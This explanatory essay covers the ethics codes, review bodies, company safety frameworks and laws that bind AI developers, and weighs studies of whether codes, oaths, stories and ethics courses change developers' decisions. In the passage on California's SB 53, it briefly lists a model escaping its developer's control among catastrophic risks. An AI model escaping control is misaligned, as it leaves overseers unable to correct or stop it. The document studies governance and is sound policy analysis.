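# Professional responsibility and ethics training for AI developers: what codes, review panels and company policies require, and whether they change outcomes

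## What AI developers are required to do, and who can enforce it

Professional responsibility means the duties that people in a line of work owe to the public as well as to their employers and clients. Doctors, lawyers and civil engineers have long had such duties. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have them too, from four sources. Professional societies publish codes of ethics, universities and conferences review research, employers set rules for their staff, and since about 2023 governments have passed laws specifically on AI. Most of these sources also encourage or require ethics training, which includes any course, module or workshop meant to improve how people notice, judge or act on ethical problems in their work.

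The professional codes apply to individuals, who are personally responsible for a breach. In the American statutes, a "developer" is a company, and the company pays any fine, no matter who made the decision. The codes give the fullest description of good conduct but have almost no sanctions behind them. The American duties that carry fines apply to a few companies and cover a narrow range of extreme risks.

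### Professional codes

A code of ethics is a written statement of duties from a professional society or an employer. The best known in computing is the Code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists and software professionals. ACM (2018) addressed its Code to everyone in computing, including students and teachers. The 2018 Code replaced a 1992 version. The society's president recalled that in 1992 many members thought of their work as purely technical.

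Principle 1.2 of the Code, "Avoid harm", requires developers whose well-meant work accidentally injures people to undo or reduce the damage as far as possible. They must also report "any signs of system risks" that could hurt people. If their superiors do nothing, they may need to turn to whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger at one's employer, through internal channels or to outsiders. The principle also cautions that careless reports can do harm. Principle 2.5, on evaluating risks, requires developers to take "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict what a system will do in future, the team must keep reassessing it in use or not deploy it. This rule is demanding for large AI models because their makers often discover new capabilities after release.

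The IEEE, a larger society that covers electrical engineering and computing, has a shorter code. Its members promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

The older *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (1999), which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly approved, goes into more detail than either. It applies to "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer". Engineers may approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe", and only if it passes appropriate tests and does not diminish privacy. They must also disclose "any actual or potential danger to the user, the public, or the environment" to the appropriate people or authorities. Managers may not ask an engineer to do anything that conflicts with the code, or punish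 anyone for voicing ethical concerns about a project.

Both societies leave difficult ethical decisions to the developer's judgement. The ACM warns that its Code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and the joint code contains much the same warning. Some duties conflict. For example, a developer should keep an employer's secrets unless they are evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the Code, and even then should disclose them only to appropriate authorities. Two careful people could make opposite decisions about the same internal memo and both cite the Code in their defence. The Code is therefore a poor basis for punishment, although this ambiguity is tolerable in a guide to reflection.

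The penalties are light in any case. Under principle 4.2, an ACM member who sees a breach "should consider" reporting it to the society, which may take remedial action under a separate enforcement policy. The heaviest penalty that either the ACM or the IEEE provides for is loss of membership. The joint code has no enforcement clause. It classes violations as "inconsistent with being a professional software engineer", but there is no body that grants that status and could revoke it.

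Nobody needs a licence to build an AI system, so a developer whom the ACM expels can keep working, whereas a surgeon who loses a licence must stop operating. The ACM also cannot discipline most developers, because it has roughly 100,000 members and there are tens of millions of software developers worldwide. Some Canadian provinces restrict the title "engineer", but a person may write the same software under another title. In the United States, the national council that sets engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after fewer than a hundred candidates had sat it. The AI laws that three US states passed in 2025 and 2026 put duties on companies and do not license individuals.

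### Research rules

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve an institution's research on human subjects; other countries have equivalent committees. The federal regulation governing these boards defines a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact, or whose identifiable private information they use. An IRB therefore reviews a study in which volunteers confide in a chatbot. It generally does not review the training of a model on public web text, or a test of a model that involves no people. The regulation mostly does not cover a company that pays for its own research, unless the company wants approval for something like a medical device.

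The regulation also directs the board to weigh risks to participants but not the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. This excludes much of what worries people about AI. For example, researchers can treat the volunteers in a face-recognition study impeccably and still produce a tool for tracking a minority.

Ethics boards are also limited by their members' expertise, as an ACM teaching case illustrates. A medical research team gets approval from its ethics board to link three data sets, on the grounds that the data are anonymous or public. A team member then finds a bug and proposes publishing the source code so that others can check it. The ACM advises going back to the board first, but adds that board members may lack the technical knowledge to see that releasing the code could amount to releasing the data.

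Where an IRB has jurisdiction, it can refuse a study or halt one already under way. Federal officials can suspend an institution's permission to run federally funded research on people.

Conference rules cover AI research even when it has no human subjects. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, authors have had to complete a checklist since 2021. They state whether the paper discusses its limitations and possible harms to society, whether they put safeguards on risky data or models, how they paid and instructed any crowd workers, and whether an institutional review board (IRB) approved work that needed it. Answering "no" honestly is not in itself a reason for rejection, but the organisers reject papers submitted without the checklist. Reviewers who see a problem can flag the paper for ethics review. Rejection is the main sanction, and it comes after the authors have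 finished the work. The checklist does not apply to companies that don't submit papers.

### Employer policies

The most strongly enforced rules for an individual developer are usually the employer's. Following the company's code of conduct is usually a condition of employment, and an employee who breaks it can be fired. Most of the code protects the company or restates the law, covering confidentiality, conflicts of interest, bribery, harassment and data security. Annual training on these subjects is common and often compulsory, with a quiz at the end and a record that the employee passed.

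Some companies also have rules about the products themselves. Responsible AI work is the usual name for tasks meant to find and reduce harms from a company's AI systems, such as fairness tests, documentation and product review. Microsoft, for instance, publishes a Responsible AI Standard that requires teams to complete an impact assessment, and it sends sensitive uses to a central office for further scrutiny. Such an office is a review panel, which is a group inside or outside an organisation that examines a project or product for ethical or safety problems and either advises on it or decides about it. A panel that only advises depends on a manager being willing to act on its advice.

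The companies that build the most capable models have gone further by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In outline, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests new models against that threshold and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches it, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

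All of these policies share a weakness, because the body that writes the rules also enforces them and may rewrite them. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications, including weapons, that the company would not pursue, but Google removed the list in February 2025. Outside auditors have checked companies' conduct against the companies' own frameworks and reported breaches, but until 2026 no American authority could fine a company for a breach.

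An employer's rules can also conflict with a profession's. Under the ACM Code, a developer should follow an employer's policies unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to, and must accept the consequences of breaking them. An employer can dismiss a developer for breaking company policy, but the ACM has no comparable penalty for a developer who breaks the Code by following that policy.

### The AI literacy duty in the European Union

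Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act looks like the closest thing in law to a general training requirement. It took effect on 2 February 2025 and applies to "providers", who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", the organisations that use them at work. In its original form, it required both groups to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Either a course on ethics or a course on using an office chatbot could count towards this.

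The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened the AI literacy duty by replacing the article that imposed it. The new text took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering their staff's backgrounds and the people on whom they will use the system. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators wrote in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and put an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

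The old duty was at least tied to what staff knew, but the new one is tied to the firm's effort, so a firm that runs any reasonable course has probably met it.

Enforcement of Article 4 was already weak before it was amended. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act's list of fines leaves out Article 4, which he called a strange way to write an obligation. National authorities can still supervise compliance, and National Law Review (2025) reported the Commission's position that they would do so from 3 August 2026, with each member state's law setting any penalties. Firms should keep a record of what they did but need no outside certificate. Anyone harmed by a firm's neglect of the duty may also be able to sue. Both accounts predate the amendment. The new article also contains no fine of its own, and its softer wording should make a breach harder to prove.

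### China's ethics committees

China regulates the review of research and development, whereas the EU article regulates staff knowledge. China's general rules from 2023, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), require every organisation that does ethically sensitive research to set up a review committee. The sensitive topics include AI models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life.

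On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued a version specific to AI, again on a trial basis and with immediate effect. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full unofficial translation. The rules apply to universities, research institutions, medical institutions and companies whose AI work may pose ethical risks, for instance to human dignity, health or public order. Each must have a committee with experts in AI technology, ethics and law, or send its projects to an outside service centre.

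To apply, the person in charge of a project must submit a plan that covers the algorithms, data sources and intended users, along with an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to review the project's benefit to human well-being, its fairness, transparency and privacy protection, how far users can control it, and whether records make it possible to trace responsibility. They approve the project, require changes or reject it within 30 days, or longer in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee generally checks the project again at least once a year, and it can suspend or end the work.

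Three kinds of project need a second review by experts whom the government convenes:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety or health is at risk

A sizeable exception applies to projects that already go through another registration or approval process, such as the one for generative AI services. If that process includes ethical requirements, the project may not need the second review.

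On paper, China's AI ethics review covers much more than an American IRB's. The committee must consider a technology's effects on society, which an IRB must leave aside, and it reviews commercial development as well as academic studies. But "ethics" here also has a political meaning. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summed up the committees' task under the earlier draft as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. The first-line reviewers also work for the organisation they review, although the rules call for measures to keep them independent. The AI measures set no fine for breaches. They refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so any penalty for skipping a review depends on those laws.

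### State laws on frontier AI

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and three states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text reproduced in the legal database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

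Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most powerful models. In effect, the statute makes the voluntary frontier safety framework mandatory. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and it has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act also protects certain employees who report dangers.

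The framework covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not address harms such as bias in a hiring tool. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

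The Act also lets each company set its own thresholds, which the company must then follow. A company may change a commitment that becomes inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can sue a large company that fails to follow its framework, leaves out a required document, hides an incident or makes a false statement about its compliance. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company right at the revenue threshold and far less for the largest companies, which may well worry more about publicity.

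*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. The companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that moves faster than detailed rules. The argument depends on public bodies checking the evidence, which is the less developed part of the design. *Trust but Verify* concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

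New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large companies must implement, publish and follow a safety framework (Davis Polk, 2026). The amendments brought the Act closer to California's by adopting the same $500 million threshold and cutting the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Unlike California, New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

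Illinois has gone furthest in requiring verification. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

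Congress could still override all three. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that two House members drafted in June 2026 to override state laws for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

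### Six levels of outcome

Whether any of these duties works depends on how success is defined. Studies of codes, courses and review measure different outcomes, and people often cite a result about one outcome as if it applied to another. An example helps to distinguish them. A developer is building a weather assistant that needs to know which city the user is in. A manager tells the developer to also store every user's precise movements, because the data might be useful some day.

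Under the ACM Code, a system should collect "only the minimum amount of personal information necessary". The joint software engineering code also requires engineers to respect the privacy of the people their software affects. European data protection law has a similar rule, and companies can be fined for breaking it. An IRB would probably never see the project, since it is a product and not a study. SB 53 does not cover it either. The table shows what success would mean at each of six levels, from what the developer knows to what happens to users.

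| Level of outcome | What success would look like |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The developer can state the rule about collecting the minimum, for instance in a quiz after a course. |
| Judgement | The developer sees that the manager's request breaks the rule, and can explain who might get hurt and how. |
| Intention | The developer tells a researcher, "I would object to this." |
| Conduct | The developer does object, or refuses, or builds the version that stores only the city. |
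| Product | The assistant that reaches users stores the city and nothing more. |
| Harm | Fewer users suffer because a stalker, a thief or an insurer got hold of their movements. |

Success at one row doesn't guarantee success at the next. Someone who gets full marks on the quiz may not notice that the rule applies to a routine request on a busy afternoon. Intention is easy to measure, often with a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read short descriptions of situations and say what they would do. But participants face no pressure from a manager, and their answers don't put their jobs at risk. A developer may also sincerely object to a task without changing the outcome, because the manager can give it to a colleague.

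A product can also improve without its developers learning anything. A company lawyer who fears a fine, for example, may remove the location log from the design. A study that looked only at the product might then credit the ethics course for the improvement.

The duties are ultimately meant to prevent harm, which is the hardest outcome to observe. If the assistant never stores users' movements, no thief can steal that record, and nobody can identify the users who would have been harmed. To measure the effect of a rule, a researcher would have to compare many products or companies that did and did not adopt it, over several years, and rule out the other differences between them.

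## Experiments: does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

The best-known experiment on codes of ethics in computing, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), measured participants' intentions. The researchers showed the ACM Code to some participants but not others, then asked all of them how they would act in 11 awkward situations at work. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the situations. Teachers and press officers have since presented this as evidence that the Code has no effect, but the study was too small to establish that.

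### The 2018 experiment

The experiment adapted one that Cleek and Leonard published in 1998, in which corporate codes made no significant difference to business students' decisions. McNamara and colleagues first interviewed other researchers in the field to find dilemmas that software developers face. The interviewees struggled to recall ethical decisions of their own or seemed uncomfortable discussing them, so the team turned to Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six topics. They wrote 15 vignettes from the posts, took six more from Cleek and Leonard, and tried all 21 on nine graduate students. They favoured vignettes on which the graduate students disagreed when choosing the final 11, reasoning that people don't need a code to decide easy cases.

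The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. The students earned extra credit, and a survey company recruited the professionals. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), read that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the Code with a link to the full text. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the backbone was "strong ethical standards".

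All participants then chose between two actions in each vignette or answered "unsure". One vignette was modelled on an engineer who took self-driving-car code home from Waymo. Participants could copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

The researchers compared the groups' answers to each vignette using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's ranks tend to be higher. Eleven tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a roughly 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so the researchers applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. After this correction, no vignette showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, for students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the Code did not change this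 result.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The table gives the professionals' answers to the eight vignettes whose topics the paper names.

| Vignette | Chose the first option, shown the Code (49 people) | Chose the first option, control (56 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intellectual property | 71% | 50% |
| Responsibility to report | 71% | 59% |
| Code quality | 65% | 54% |
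| Test-evading software (Volkswagen) | 43% | 38% |
| Honesty to customers | 51% | 48% |
| Taking data home (Waymo) | 10% | 11% |
| Staff and time management | 22% | 29% |
| Collecting user data | 31% | 39% |

Some of these gaps would matter a great deal if they were real. Whether the experiment could have detected them depends on its statistical power, the chance that a study finds an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose that about half of all developers would choose the first option in some vignette. With groups of 49 and 56, the gap between the two percentages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

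$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{49} + \tfrac{1}{56}\right)} \approx 0.098,$$

or 9.8 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent threshold, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 27 points. That is before any correction for multiple tests. Under the strictest threshold that the correction can impose with 11 tests, the figure rises to about 36 points. Few people would expect a page of principles to move a quarter of experienced developers from one answer to the other.

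In the "responsibility to report" vignette, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code chose the first option, compared with 33 of the 56 in the control group. This 12.5-point gap was counted as no effect, but the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point shift away from that option to a 31-point shift towards it. An experiment this size would detect a true effect of 12.5 points only about one time in four, and detecting it reliably would take about 225 developers in each group. The paper gives the wording of the two options only in its supplementary materials, so its table does not show whether people who saw the Code leaned towards reporting or away from it.

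The widest gap, 21 points, was in one of the two vignettes on intellectual property. On its own, it would have counted as statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 (the probability of a gap at least that wide if the Code did nothing). But correcting for 11 results lowers the threshold to roughly 0.005. The gap was probably due to chance, since among the students, 45 per cent of those who saw the Code chose the first option, compared with 47 per cent of the controls.

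The null result is still somewhat informative. The Volkswagen vignette asked whether participants would write software to cheat a regulator's test, which the Code clearly prohibits. Professionals who had just seen the Code were, if anything, slightly more willing to write it. The data make it unlikely that the Code reduced willingness by more than about 13 points. If reading the Code doesn't change what people say they would do, it is unlikely to change what they do under pressure from a real manager.

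The experiment, though, compared the text of the Code only with a general appeal to ethics, because the control group had also read that the company prized ethics. Of the 168 participants, 159 already thought that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important to an organisation's success. Having participants read a code once also doesn't test most of its uses. McNamara and colleagues list others, such as training staff, preparing them for problems, and giving them a reason to decline an unethical task. That last use depends on the manager and colleagues also recognising the code, so an experiment on people answering alone at a screen could not test it.

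Accounts of the result mostly leave out these limits. NC State titled its press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, although in it Murphy-Hill says more carefully that the team was "unable to find any effect". A Carnegie Mellon lecture slide gives the finding in one sentence, introduced by "Research shows". Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The paper cites six earlier studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect.

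### Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal

Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to keep within pollution limits only when the software detected an inspection. After the vignettes, McNamara and colleagues asked participants whether any of the situations reminded them of news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had said they would write the test-evading software. Of the 44 students who did not mention it, 12 had said they would (p = 0.013). Among the professionals, 42 of 105 had said they would write it, and only one mentioned the scandal.

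The researchers suggested that developers might make better decisions if they saw the parallels between their own work and notorious cases. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, a short review of the paper, Anandayuvaraj (2022) noted the small sample but took up the idea, adding that the industry has many scandals to use as lessons.

The evidence that knowing about the Volkswagen scandal affected students' decisions is thin, though the idea is reasonable. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, including how much they care about ethics. Someone who recognises the case also knows that Volkswagen was caught and had paid out some $30 billion by 2017. Refusing to repeat a famous crime takes less judgement than spotting an unfamiliar one, and the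 paper reports no test of whether these students chose differently in the other ten vignettes.

### Reminding machine learning engineers about bias

Experiments on working AI developers are rare, and one review of 161 studies of industry practice found only two controlled experiments. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an unusually large experiment that evaluated participants' algorithms rather than their intentions. About 400 machine learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Around four in five were on a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers tested the algorithms on 20,000 new people whose real test scores they knew, and on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

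A control group received training data that was unrepresentative in realistic ways, and a second group received representative data. A third group received the unrepresentative data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Better data helped most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data.

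A code of ethics resembles the reminder more than the technical paper. If the result carries over to codes, a developer who reads that systems should be fair may well take more care but still not know what to do about a skewed sample. A study that measures only intentions would not detect this problem, because an engineer can sincerely promise to avoid bias and still build a biased algorithm.

### Moral reminders and honesty oaths

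Psychologists have also tested the more general idea that people behave better just after being reminded of a moral rule. The classic experiment is by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), who argued that most people cheat a little, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. A reminder of morality should therefore reduce cheating.

In one experiment, 229 participants searched grids for pairs of numbers adding up to exactly 10, with a chance of winning $10 for every grid they reported solving. Beforehand, they spent two minutes writing down either the Ten Commandments they could remember or ten books they had read at school. Among participants who could keep their worksheets and report any score they liked, the book group claimed 4.22 grids on average and the Commandments group 2.77. Where cheating was impossible, both groups solved about three. The effect was large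 for such a short writing task, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.48.

Mazar, Amir and Ariely's result did not replicate. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, reran the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a protocol that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Those who recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books, a negligible difference in the opposite direction to the original effect (d = −0.04). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which excludes a reduction anywhere near the original 1.45. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and more religious samples did not respond differently.

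Participants in the replication hardly cheated, which limits what we can conclude from it about reminders in general. In the book group, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original. A reminder cannot reduce cheating much when there is so little of it, so whether reminders work when the temptation is stronger remains an open question.

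An oath goes further than a reminder because the person has to make a commitment. Earlier results were mixed. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages from future managers fell from 56 to 41 per cent with a truth-telling oath, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The multi-study paper *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small average benefit from oaths (d = 0.13), but in one of its studies the oath made people less honest.

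*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) examined why results varied so much. The study tested 21 oaths, which 44 researchers had helped to propose and select, on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online task, declared their income and paid 35 per cent tax on whatever they declared. They could lie without consequences. With no oath, 21 per cent of the tax went unpaid, according to Young's (2025) summary, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*. Ten oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most successful nearly halved evasion.

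The other 11 had no detectable effect. As Young describes them, these were mostly statements about a person's moral character or vague social responsibilities, such as "I am an honest person". In the most effective oath, participants declared that they would be honest when reporting their final income from that particular task. Typing the oath out worked better than ticking a box. Neither the experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best.

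This result is mixed for professional codes. Words alone can change conduct, even when people can gain by lying and nobody is checking. But the IEEE's code, though written as a promise, resembles the weaker oaths because its commitments are broad and members do not repeat them before each decision. A statement typed by an engineer just before a release, confirming that they ran the required tests on this model and reported every failure, would be closer to the most effective oath. None of these experiments tested such a statement with developers. A tax return also has one honest answer, whereas a developer deciding how much user data to keep may not notice that the decision raises a moral question.

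### Stories about a developer's own system

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on that last problem in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI). They began by observing meetings at a technology organisation that had templates, training and a committed governance team. Many of its data scientists ignored all of it or filled in the minimum. One, asked about a project's risks, replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspected that years of headlines about race and gender bias had led people to assume that responsible AI covered only those subjects. The Volkswagen idea has a similar difficulty, because people may easily dismiss a famous scandal as somebody else's problem.

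One proposed remedy was "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm from the developer's own system, designed to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. A language model wrote the stories from a description of the project. In one example, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

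To test the stories, the team advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general, so as not to attract only enthusiasts for responsible AI, and screened out many applicants who had a strong interest in it. The analysis covered 29 practitioners, who each examined one of their own projects using two fairness sections from Microsoft's impact assessment template. Everyone did the first section without help. For the second, a randomly chosen group saw sticky stories, and the others saw ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a single simple prompt.

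| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes on first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The differences in the second section remained after the researchers controlled for each person's performance in the first, experience, and prior interest in responsible AI. One participant who worked on code generation first said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and listed no harms in two minutes. After reading the stories, this participant conceded that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English. In the other group, one participant asked whether it was all right to copy and paste a story as the answer. The few participants who already championed responsible AI did about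 equally well with either kind of story.

This is better evidence for stories than the Volkswagen finding because participants were randomly assigned to read one kind of story or another. It concerns judgement, specifically whether people notice possible harms, and the measures are rough. Time on the task includes reading time, and participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more diligent than usual. Counting categories of harm also doesn't measure whether participants picked out the likely ones, which matters because the stories were deliberately severe and surprising, and some participants found them far-fetched. The comparison with no stories is weaker because the stories always came second, when participants had already practised.

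Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described steps such as stricter checks on data labels, more diverse recruitment for data collection and new safety filters. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change to a system. People who had acted were probably more likely to answer, and the researchers did not inspect the systems to verify the answers.

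## Evaluations of ethics courses and workshops

Ethics courses can spend weeks teaching people to notice ethical problems and reason about them, whereas reading a code of ethics or a story about harm takes minutes. Students usually score higher on tests of judgement and intention after a course, but few evaluators have followed students beyond these tests. In computing, some of the largest gains come from small studies that questioned the same people before and after a single session, with no control group.

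### Forms of training and how teachers test them

The traditional form of ethics training is a stand-alone course, usually a semester long, in which students read ethical theory and discuss cases such as biased face recognition. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 syllabuses for such courses. The most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI. Critics worry that students who learn ethics separately from programming will conclude that ethics is not really part of computing.

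Embedded modules are a response to that worry. In Harvard University's Embedded EthiCS programme, which made the model popular, philosophers and computer scientists jointly design sessions for existing technical courses. A module usually takes a single class or less. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise of this kind, in which students on an algorithms course look for the safest path instead of the shortest.

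Many computing students are not required to study ethics. Dougherty cites a review of 250 computing programmes, of which 33 per cent required a stand-alone ethics course. In a separate sample of 100 American bachelor's programmes, 55 per cent required some ethics teaching, either as a stand-alone course or as part of other courses.

Employers mostly use workshops and online compliance modules. Workshops typically combine a talk with a discussion, a game or worked cases, while employees click through the modules alone.

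University teachers set essays and exams, but when they evaluate the course itself, they mostly ask students how satisfied they were and how aware of ethical problems they now feel, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026). Workshop organisers tend to give participants a questionnaire before and after the workshop. The quiz at the end of a compliance module is at best evidence that people know the material.

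### What the pooled results show

Researchers have evaluated ethics courses in science, medicine and business for decades, and several teams have combined the results. In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), Antes, Murphy and colleagues found only a modest average benefit. In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), Watts and colleagues found a moderate one after pooling 150 effect sizes from 66 studies of 106 courses in the sciences, with 10,069 participants. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009), which covered 25 programmes, found that business courses had only a minimal effect on people's ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

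Averages like these combine strong studies with weak ones. Some evaluators compare students with a control group, while others only compare the same students before and after the course. In medicine, *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) found 26 evaluations with quantitative results. Five described random assignment, and only one had tests before and after the course, a control group and a later follow-up.

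Randomised trials are better evidence, and there are more of them than one would expect from the computing literature. Noetel and Basarkod (2026) summarise their review of 92 randomised trials, with 12,693 students in 20 countries, in *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong*. In 54 of the trials, the control group had no ethics lessons. Students who had the lessons were better at recognising ethical issues, gave better reasons for their decisions, and put more weight on doing the right thing. Four in five trials showed meaningful gains.

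In an earlier analysis of 66 trials, students who had ethics lessons scored an average of 0.54 standard deviations higher than control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the lessons outscored about 71 per cent of those who did not. Students were assigned to the lessons at random, so the gain can't be due to the kind of student who signs up for ethics.

Many of these students were schoolchildren, though, and results from primary schools may not carry over to engineers working to deadlines. The review also did not measure long-term behaviour. Noetel and Basarkod note that people who reason better about morality are more likely to help others and less likely to become juvenile delinquents, but this correlation doesn't establish whether teaching moral reasoning changes behaviour.

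### Which kinds of teaching work better

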